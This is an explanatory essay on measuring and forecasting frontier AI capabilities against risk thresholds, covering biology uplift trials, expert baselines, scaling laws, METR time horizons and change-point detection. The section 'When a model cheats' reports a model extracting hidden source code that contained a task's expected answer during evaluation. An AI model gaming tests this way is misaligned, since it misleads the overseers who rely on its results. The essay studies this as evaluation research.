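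Nine successes are too few to show much. If the models made no difference, each success was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four came from the group with models was 25%. If the models tripled the odds of success, that chance was 4%. The result therefore makes a tripling about six times less probable relative to no effect than it was before, but a doubling only 2.4 times less. An evaluator who initially gave a doubling a 20% probability, with no effect as the only alternative, should still give it nearly 10%.

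Less demanding measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it uses much more of the data.

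Whether this puts the models of mid-2025 below the danger line depends on how much uplift counts as dangerous. If the line were at a threefold increase, the interval would support "below the line" for novices, but if it were at 1.5, close to the middle of the interval, the trial would support neither answer. The number of additional successes also depends on the base rate. For the three central tasks together, the estimated ratio is 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, that means about two additional successes per hundred people who try, or about nine at the upper limit. Someone has to judge whether that increase is tolerable, because a trial can't determine it.

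A single trial also gives only one point on the curve that relates capability to uplift. To find where the curve reaches a dangerous level, researchers would have to repeat the trial with stronger models, and each repetition takes months. The models in this trial are already more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because more practised users, or better tools built around the models, could get stronger results. In their trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis.

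The reason the models helped so little affects how much we should expect stronger ones to help. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which is hard to teach through text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But researchers at SecureBio and RAND who read the participants' transcripts found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. More accurate models would remove that obstacle even if novices' manual skill stayed the same. If wrong advice was the main problem, the danger line for novices may be not far above the scores of 2025 models.

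There is also more than one danger line, because actors start with different resources. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes each actor as starting with part of a ladder already built from money, staff, materials and expertise, to which a model adds rungs. The same model may leave a novice far short of a weapon but take a well-equipped laboratory the rest of the way. A null result with novices is therefore weak evidence about a threshold such as CB-2, which concerns expert teams.

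### Expert baselines

A cheaper way to place the danger line is to give human experts the same test and use their average score as a candidate. This seems natural when the threshold is about whether an AI can replace experts.

If the line is an expert-level score, models crossed it some time ago. CSIS cites a 2025 UK AI Security Institute report that leading models had surpassed expert baselines on various biology and chemistry tests. Yet Hong and colleagues chose models with strong scores on biology benchmarks for their trial, and novices who used them did no better on the main outcome than novices who didn't. An expert-level score on those tests therefore didn't mark the point at which novices could do the laboratory work.

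One reason, the researchers suggest, is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and can often spot a wrong answer, while a novice may not know what to ask or when to doubt the reply. The gap narrows when the task is only to write a plan. In another study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. The danger line for planning could therefore be far from the line for carrying out the plan on the same benchmark.

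A model that scores above the experts could therefore be on either side of the danger line. A score well below theirs is some evidence that the model is below the line, provided that the comparison is fair. The expert baseline is also uncertain. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average of nine experts has a standard error of 5 points. Evaluators must also choose whether to compare the model with the average expert, the best one or a team.

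Comparing a model fairly with human experts is hard. For Claude Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a test in which the model had to design RNA sequences. The human experts could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had a graphics processor, one million tokens and two hours for its tools. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, estimates that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. At the prices it quotes, the experts' time would cost $300 to $750 and the tokens $50, so the difference in resources might be larger than estimated if the processor is left out. Because a larger budget might close the gap in scores, the reviewers ask Anthropic to show how the model's result changes as its budget grows.

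### Asking experts to put a risk on each score

Unlike a trial or a baseline, expert elicitation can produce what the formula requires, a best estimate of the danger line with a standard deviation. An analyst asks specialists how likely some harm would be if a model scored 40%, 60% or 80% on a test, draws a curve through the answers, and finds the score at which the curve reaches the highest risk the developer will accept.

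Suppose one expert thinks a certain kind of attack would succeed 2% of the time with help from a model that scores 40% on the benchmark, 4% of the time if the model scores 60%, and 8% of the time if it scores 80%. The risk doubles every 20 points. If the developer will accept a success rate of up to 5%, the danger line is at a score of about 66%. A second expert who thinks the risk is half as large at every score would put the line at about 86%. Experts on rare disasters often disagree by far more than a factor of two, and in this example each further factor of two moves the line another 20 points.

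The experts' disagreement gives a first estimate of the line's standard deviation, but it leaves out any mistake they share. Hong's trial gives some indication of how large such a mistake can be. Before the results were known, a companion study asked subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) what share of participants would succeed at the three central tasks. They predicted 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI models. At 27%, about 21 of the 77 people with models would have succeeded, but only four did.

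The forecasters overestimated the success rate of the group with models by a factor of five. If the first expert in the example had made the same error, even a perfect score on the test would correspond to a success rate of only 3%, and the danger line would be above the top of the scale. The forecasters' predicted ratio between the two groups, 2.25, was within the trial's 95% interval for the main outcome (0.24 to 2.62), so they seem to have misjudged mainly how hard the work was. The errors didn't all go in one direction, because growing cells turned out to be much easier for novices than the researchers had expected.

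One trial is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but it suggests that experts may estimate relative risk more reliably than absolute risk. Drawing a line from a maximum acceptable risk requires an estimate of absolute risk. Of these methods, only elicitation readily supports a verdict of either "above the line" or "below the line". How far that verdict can be trusted depends on how accurate the experts have been on questions that were later resolved.

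The method also requires the developer to name a maximum acceptable risk, which most developers haven't done. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

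### Graded exercises with experts

For its highest biological threshold, Anthropic now relies largely on people's judgement of what a model helps experts to produce. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the previous release, explains that the models keep saturating the formal tests, so Anthropic no longer learns much from a pass and turns to red teaming, uplift trials, tabletop exercises and surveys.

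The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model, describes two such exercises from November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in his newsletter, thezvi. One exercise involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Participants worked on their task for up to 16 hours with the model's help, and graders then rated their reports.

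Some results sound alarming. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, that is 120 hours of work done in 16 hours. Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in the first and 14 in the second said that they could not have completed the task in the time available without the model. Others were reassuring. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited literature that was only superficially relevant. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

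The feasibility ratings are the best evidence here that the model is below the danger line, because a plan that wouldn't work is a poor substitute for a scarce expert. The ratings may still be too low, because teams reported significant operational problems. The card attributes these partly to the product and its tools, and a better-organised team might have avoided them.

The time savings support neither answer, because graders estimated them without comparing against people who did the task without the model, and nobody has said how many days saved would amount to replacing an expert. The participants' statements are even weaker evidence. In Hong's trial, people who used AI models came to think them less useful over the eight weeks, while people without access came to believe more strongly that the models would have helped. The sample is also small, so 13 out of 16 participants agreeing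 is compatible with anything from 57% to 93% of such participants agreeing.

Relying on few experts is a recurring weakness. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but noted that the decision may have rested on fewer than ten experts, with three of them assessing the model's help with chemical weapons. If three graders' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale, their average has a standard error of 1.2 points. The reviewers were also troubled that no outside party had checked the chemical and biological findings before release, although outside parties had checked the findings for some other risks.

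### Stating the result in advance

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 but objects that the company never said what result would have changed it. The graders' estimate of days saved rose from 8.4 to 15, and Anthropic judged that this was not enough to cross the threshold. If the next model saves 25 days, outsiders can't tell whether that will be enough, and a series of small increases might put a model past the threshold without any one of them changing the decision.

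Stelling and colleagues found the problem across the industry. The median framework scored 18%, and they concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions or check whether it has kept its word. They scored what the documents promise, not what companies do, so a careful developer with a vague document would get a low score. They recommend that developers choose measurable indicators of risk and tie each to a safeguard that must be in place when the indicator reaches a stated level.

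The usual reply is that no single score can represent a real-world threat, and much of the evidence supports this. Expert-level benchmark scores didn't translate into success in the laboratory, and the same model poses different risks depending on who uses it. The Frontier Model Forum says that automated benchmarks are quick to run but often don't fully show what a model can do. A developer that promised to act only at 80% on some test would also be free to ignore a danger that the test had missed.

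This is a good argument against a single score, but a developer should still state a rule in advance. Without one, people can choose whichever measure suits them after seeing the results. If a model is above the line and each of four independent measures still has a 30% chance of looking reassuring, there is a 76% chance that at least one will. Having several measures also makes it easier for a critic to find an alarming result about a harmless model.

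A developer could commit to a rule that combines several results, such as treating the threshold as crossed if two or more teams submit reports rated at least 6 out of 10 for feasibility. It could also estimate how likely that outcome is for a model above the line and for one below it. If the probabilities are 60% and 5%, seeing the outcome would multiply the odds of a crossing by 12, while not seeing it would divide them by only 2.4. Writing these figures down beforehand would make clear that seeing the outcome is much stronger evidence for a crossing than not seeing it is against one.

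Committing to a criterion in advance doesn't rule out correcting it. After their trial had ended, Hong and colleagues found that their standard for success at producing virus particles was too strict for the materials they had supplied. They lowered it before they knew which participants had used AI models, so they couldn't have chosen the new standard to favour either group. A developer could similarly revise its rule before the test and publish its reason. It would sometimes have to, because the thresholds themselves change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the company's thresholds for both biological weapons and AI research since the previous report.

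A rule of this kind is hardest to write for new tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 introduced Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to check whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI calls the test exploratory (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*), which is reasonable because nobody yet knows how well a dangerous model would do on it. The test can't help place a model above or below the line until someone relates its scores to an outcome outside the test.

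## Extrapolating a trend to the threshold

Safeguards can take months to build, so a developer would like to know before training a model whether it is likely to cross a capability threshold. The usual method is to fit a curve to the results of earlier models and extend it to the threshold. The horizontal axis can be the computing power used in training, a model's general capability, or the release date, and each choice requires a different assumption about what will stay the same.

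### Training compute and task scores

Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and the loss is a measure of their average error at this. Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 found that the loss falls smoothly as developers spend more computing power, or compute, on training. Researchers call such relationships scaling laws. A common form is a power law with a floor:

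loss = floor + A × compute^(−b)

The floor is the error that no amount of training can remove. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Kearns notes that the relationship holds when developers scale model size, training data and compute in the right proportions.

A lower loss is not dangerous in itself, so the developer also needs a curve that links loss to success on a task. This is usually the S-shaped logistic curve that ECI also uses. Zhang and colleagues leave out the loss and link compute directly to the score:

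score = minimum + range / (1 + e^(−(a + s × log₁₀ compute)))

Suppose the minimum is 0, the range is 100%, and a developer's last two models scored 5% and 10% on a hacking test. The second model used ten times as much compute as the first. The logarithm of the odds of success rose from −2.94 to −2.20, a gain of 0.75. A score of 50% has log odds of 0, so reaching it would take another 2.9 tenfold increases, or about 870 times the second model's compute. If the first model's long-run score was really 4%, reaching 50% would take about 170 times the second model's compute. Kearns cites Epoch AI data in which the training compute of language models has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017. At that rate, the one-point error shortens the forecast from 3.5 years to 2.7.

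Zhang and colleagues tested whether curves of this kind hold for later models. For each of six benchmarks, they used models from one period to estimate the score that 98% of models fall below at each level of compute. They then checked this curve against models from the following three months. If it still held, about 2% of the newer models would score above it. The actual share was within two percentage points of that on four of the six benchmarks. On difficult mathematics problems, more of the newer models beat the curve than expected, which suggests that developers were getting more ability out of the same compute.

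This is encouraging for short-range forecasts, but the researchers compared the models only over the range of compute that both periods covered. The result therefore shows that the curve was fairly stable over time, but not that it extends to larger models. Knowing a model's compute reduced the prediction error on newer models by only about a fifth, compared with predicting the same top score for every model on a benchmark.

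The compute in these curves covers only the first stage of training. Later stages, which train the model to follow instructions or reason, can raise scores a great deal. Zhang and colleagues found that models fresh from the first stage scored close to the best achievable on knowledge tests, but well below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Forecasting from compute alone means assuming that these later methods won't improve much, which has been a poor assumption for mathematics.

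### From general capability to a specific task

Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, which makes it hard for outsiders to forecast capabilities from compute. Kearns describes an alternative called observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024. The analyst uses principal component analysis to condense existing models' scores on many benchmarks into one or a few capability numbers. This technique finds the combinations of scores that vary most between models. The analyst then fits a scaling curve that relates those numbers to success on the task of interest. The method needs only benchmark scores, so the same fit can include models from many developers.

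The method assumes that general and specific ability will stay related as they have been so far. In the earlier example of a model with a general index of 147 and a hacking ability of 165, it would predict 31% on the harder hacking test when the right figure was 73%. Kearns also objects that the method makes no allowance for measurement error, so it fits the quirks of the original benchmarks and does worse on new ones. The method also can't provide a date by itself, because a forecaster who concludes that models will pass the hacking test at an index of 160 still has to predict when models will reach that index.

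### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

All these curves are smooth, but in 2022 Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities don't improve smoothly. They collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and said that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities behave this way, the next model could have one even if every earlier model scored near zero.

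Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that much of the suddenness in capability gains came from how the tasks were scored. For example, a task might have ten independent steps and give credit only when a model gets all of them right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

When a benchmark gives credit only for fully correct answers, steady improvement in the individual steps produces a score that appears flat and then jumps. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, jumps became gradual increases.

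Counting only complete successes may be the right way to score a capability threshold, because an attack with nine working steps out of ten usually fails. The danger can therefore arrive quickly even if the skills behind it improve slowly. But if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, evaluators can anticipate it by scoring the individual steps. Evaluators who record only complete successes may have no warning, since a model that gets each step right 70% of the time has a 56% chance of failing all of 20 attempts at a ten-step task.

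Later work supports a middle position. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which task scores were noisy and only weakly related to the loss. In their own data, models that had only been pretrained sometimes scored lower than smaller ones, but the best scores at each level of compute rose much more consistently. This frontier of best scores is therefore easier to forecast than any one model's score, which is useful because a frontier model will probably be the first to cross a threshold.

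### METR's time horizon

Plotting capability against release date requires no data on compute, but it needs a scale that lasts for years, and most benchmarks saturate too soon. METR measured each task's difficulty by how long a person takes to do it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this put one-second chores and eight-hour research problems on the same scale, so a single line could run from GPT-2 to the models of 2025.

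The first step is to assign a length to each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses experts' estimates. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks.

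The next step is to fit a logistic curve to each model's results. METR (2026) gives the formula, in which t is the length of the task in human time:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% gives the 80% horizon:

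80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon h is about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply a β of about 0.6. The 80% horizon is then 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours.

METR calculates the 95% interval with a version of the bootstrap described earlier. It redraws families of tasks at random, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. To get the trend, it plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

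| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first four horizons come from the January revision of the suite by METR (2026). The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

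According to METR (2026), a time horizon describes how much human work a task contains, though people often take it to be the length of time an AI can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. The people are also new to the task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new contractor than for someone who knows the project. At a 50% horizon, a model's success rate can still vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

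### Why long horizons are uncertain

To locate the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it has been running out of such tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, none takes more than 30 hours, and METR had human times for only five of the 31. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The original suite had a similar shortage. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that the original suite had just 14 tasks in that range.

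With so few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on results on other tasks. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing these failures shortened the horizon because a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks had a larger effect, reducing the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of optimisation tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on. Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

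In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalised steep slopes and so made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling and enough to move a forecast date by one or two months.

The human times are a larger source of error. METR calculates that 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. Some of the tasks classed as longest are probably in that group only because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the best models. A rough correction would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of this estimate.

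*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% whichever way it treated the human times. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would change the slope, but the reanalysis could not test for this bias.

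The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which may have made growth in those years look faster than it was.

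### When a model cheats

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
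| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the fastest rate METR has reported. Different rows can be defended. A model that cheats hasn't shown it can do the task honestly, but it might have been able to, so counting every such attempt as a failure could understate its ability. Finding a way around the rules also takes some skill, though not the skill the task was meant to measure.

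METR did not consider any of the three values robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR had reasoned similarly about an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was on trend. Using the trend this way is reasonable when the measurement is uncertain, but evaluators can't then count the result as new evidence for the trend, and they are more likely to miss a model that really has jumped ahead.

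In November 2026 METR released a new version with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026, relaying MIT Technology Review) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

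### From 12 hours to a work-month

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time until it reaches a given length is:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold length / current horizon)

No developer's threshold specifies a number of hours, so a work-month of 167 hours serves as a stand-in here. Reaching it from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 requires growth by a factor of 13.9, or 3.8 doublings. METR gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the fit goes.

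| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Time to a work-month (167 hours) | Time to a work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 25 months | 48 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | 32 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | 21 months |

The forecast for a work-month therefore ranges from early 2027 to early 2028. The statistical interval around a single fit doesn't cover this range. For the fit since 2023, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which means it would take 13 to 20 months to reach a work-month.

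A twofold error in the starting horizon matters less, because it moves the date by one doubling time, or between three and six months. Opus 4.6's error could be much larger than twofold. At the 89-day rate, the ends of its interval put a work-month 4 or 15 months away, which is almost as wide a spread as the choice of window produces. But a careful forecaster would start from the fitted line, where errors in individual models partly cancel, rather than from the latest model alone. The choice of window then matters most, especially for distant thresholds, because any error in the doubling time applies to every remaining doubling.

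The longer fit assumes that progress has had one constant rate since 2019. The shortest assumes, based on only a few models, that the rate changed around 2024 and will stay at its new level. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, attributes the fast rate to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. It expects progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the compute budget. There is little sign of a slowdown so far. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, although it is based on Anthropic's benchmark index rather than time horizons.

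The threshold's position is also uncertain. If it could be anywhere from a quarter of a work-month to four work-months, the crossing date could move by two doublings in either direction, or 6 to 13 months depending on the growth rate. The required success rate matters even more. METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, but the 80% horizon starts at only 1.2 hours. It needs 7.1 doublings to reach a work-month, which would take 31 months at the middle growth rate, compared with 16 for the 50% horizon. The 50% horizon, or an even lower one, is appropriate for someone worried about a single lucky success. Estimating when AI could replace a research team requires a higher success rate.

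### How past forecasts have turned out

METR's first forecast was too slow. In March 2025 it put the doubling time at about seven months, which implies growth by a factor of 2.4 over nine months. The actual factor in the nine months after publication was about 6, according to METR. METR had also mentioned in the original paper, based on only six data points, that the pace might have increased in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. That pace implies a factor of between 3.5 and 8 over nine months, which made it the better forecast.

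The UK AI Security Institute likewise first estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months, then revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models exceeded the revised trend too. Task length would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. These estimates also depend on the computing budget in the tests. In the Institute's earlier experiment, a larger token budget raised the best models' horizon on short cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14, an increase that would take about 13 months at the revised rate.

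These are only a few cases, and people may be more likely to write about trends that broke than about trends that held. Still, the benchmark forecasts that missed were mostly too low, including the mathematics curve of Zhang and colleagues. Forecasts of practical results have sometimes been too high. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, experts predicted a 27% success rate for novices with AI models, which was five times the actual rate.

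OpenAI's internal data show a similar gap. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to each month's two points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The doubling time is about five months, well within the range of METR's estimates, but the October horizon was less than a fifth of the 12 hours METR had measured for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier.

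The same calculation puts the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 17 minutes in October, so it hardly grew. These estimates are very rough because they extend the curve far below the two-hour tasks. They do agree with Naam's finding in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's extrapolated trend predicts. Naam concludes that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that the gap between such tasks and real work is widening. The evidence for a widening gap is much weaker in the 50% figures.

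## Detecting a change of pace: the twofold research-speed threshold

The forecasts in the previous section assume that a trend's slope stays the same, but Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns a change in slope. It applies if AI capabilities improve, or if Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice their earlier rate. Testing a single model cannot show this. An evaluator has to estimate how fast successive models improved before and after some date, then divide the later rate by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. If an index rose by 15 points a year before the date and by 30 points a year after it, the slope ratio is 2.

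Statisticians call the general problem change-point detection. The analyst has to decide whether anything changed, when it changed, and whether the change will last.

### One line or two

If progress is steady, a straight line describes the scores, apart from scatter:

score = a + b × time

Here b is the yearly gain. To describe a break at some date T, the analyst can add one of two terms, which count only for models released after T:

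jump: score = a + b × time + j

change of slope: score = a + b × time + c × (time since T)

If the slope changes by c, the yearly gain goes from b to b + c, so the slope ratio is (b + c) / b. A jump of size j doesn't change the yearly gain, so the ratio stays at 1 however large j is.

Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year. A one-time jump of 5 points puts models four months ahead of the old trend, and they stay four months ahead. If the slope doubles instead, models are four months ahead after four months and a year ahead after a year. If the danger line is 30 points away, the jump shortens the wait from 24 months to 20, while the doubling shortens it to 12.

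A line with a break always fits past scores at least as well as a straight one, because the analyst could set the extra term to zero. The improvement therefore has to be large enough to justify the extra flexibility. A common yardstick is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), on which the lower value wins:

BIC = n × ln(sum of squared errors / n) + k × ln n

Here n is the number of models and k is the number of fitted quantities. With 16 models, each extra quantity adds ln 16, or about 2.8. A change of slope adds two quantities, its size and its date, so it scores better only if it reduces the squared errors by at least 29%. Allowing a jump at the same date as well raises that minimum to 41%.

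### Why confirmation takes several models

Suppose a developer releases a model every two months, the scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year. The first model after the change will be only 2.5 points above the old trend on average, which is less than the standard deviation. The table shows how the evidence then builds up, in standard errors, if the analyst knows the old trend and the date of the change exactly.

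| Models since the break | Months since the break | Evidence that anything changed | Evidence for a new slope instead of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 12 | 7.9 | 3.5 |

Three models are enough to show that something has changed, but a one-off jump of about 5 points would produce much the same scores as a change of pace. It takes about five models, or ten months, to tell the two apart.

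Measuring the size of the change takes even longer. After six models, the 95% interval for the slope ratio would run from 1.75 to 2.25. The analyst would need about twelve models, or two years of releases, to distinguish a ratio of 1.9 from 2 at two standard errors. Real analysts need more models because they also have to estimate the old trend line and the date of the change.

Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. It had fitted a line to the scores of eight frontier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, on AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The line rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, which put the model about five months ahead. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1 point above the line, within the usual scatter. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score was weak evidence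 of where the frontier was going.

Anthropic first reported a one-time jump. In November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that a change of slope now described the scores better, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi.

### Choosing the date after seeing the scores

The analyst in the table knew when the pace had changed. In practice, analysts often try many dates and keep the one where the break fits best, which makes them more likely to find a break where none exists. Suppose progress is perfectly steady and testing a single date, fixed in advance, carries a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the analyst instead tries every date in the middle 70% of a long, evenly spaced series and applies the same test to the best one, that chance rises to nearly 20%.

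The search also tends to exaggerate the change, because it favours dates at which random scatter pulled the two slopes apart. An interval for the slope ratio that treats the chosen date as known does not account for either problem.

One remedy is to simulate many series with no break and the same scatter, search each for its best date, and count how often the improvement is as large as in the real data. Another is to take the date from outside the scores, such as the month researchers began using a new coding tool. The most convincing check is to wait for models released after the analyst has named the date, because their scores could not have influenced the choice.

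### Epoch AI's comparison of trends

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the machine-learning tasks of WeirdML. The curves ranged from one straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. One was a line with at most one break, included or left out according to BIC. Another, the "reasoning split", had separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all other models. This allowed both a jump and a change of slope.

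Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted scores that were not used to fit it. It fitted the curve to the early models, predicted the scores of later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. The main measure was the average error over the following six months. Fitting quirks in the old data does not improve a flexible curve's result on this test, so the test does not need a separate penalty for extra parameters.

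The result can also depend on which models are included. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, such as including only models that set a record on release, or only the main numbered releases of three large companies. One version filled in daily values between records, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023 rather than following a single straight line. Across these three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

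On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that Epoch AI suggests recent training has not focused on. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the comparison might have missed a break. The three measures that did speed up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily reward correct ones. They therefore can't show that progress sped up as much on work that is hard to check.

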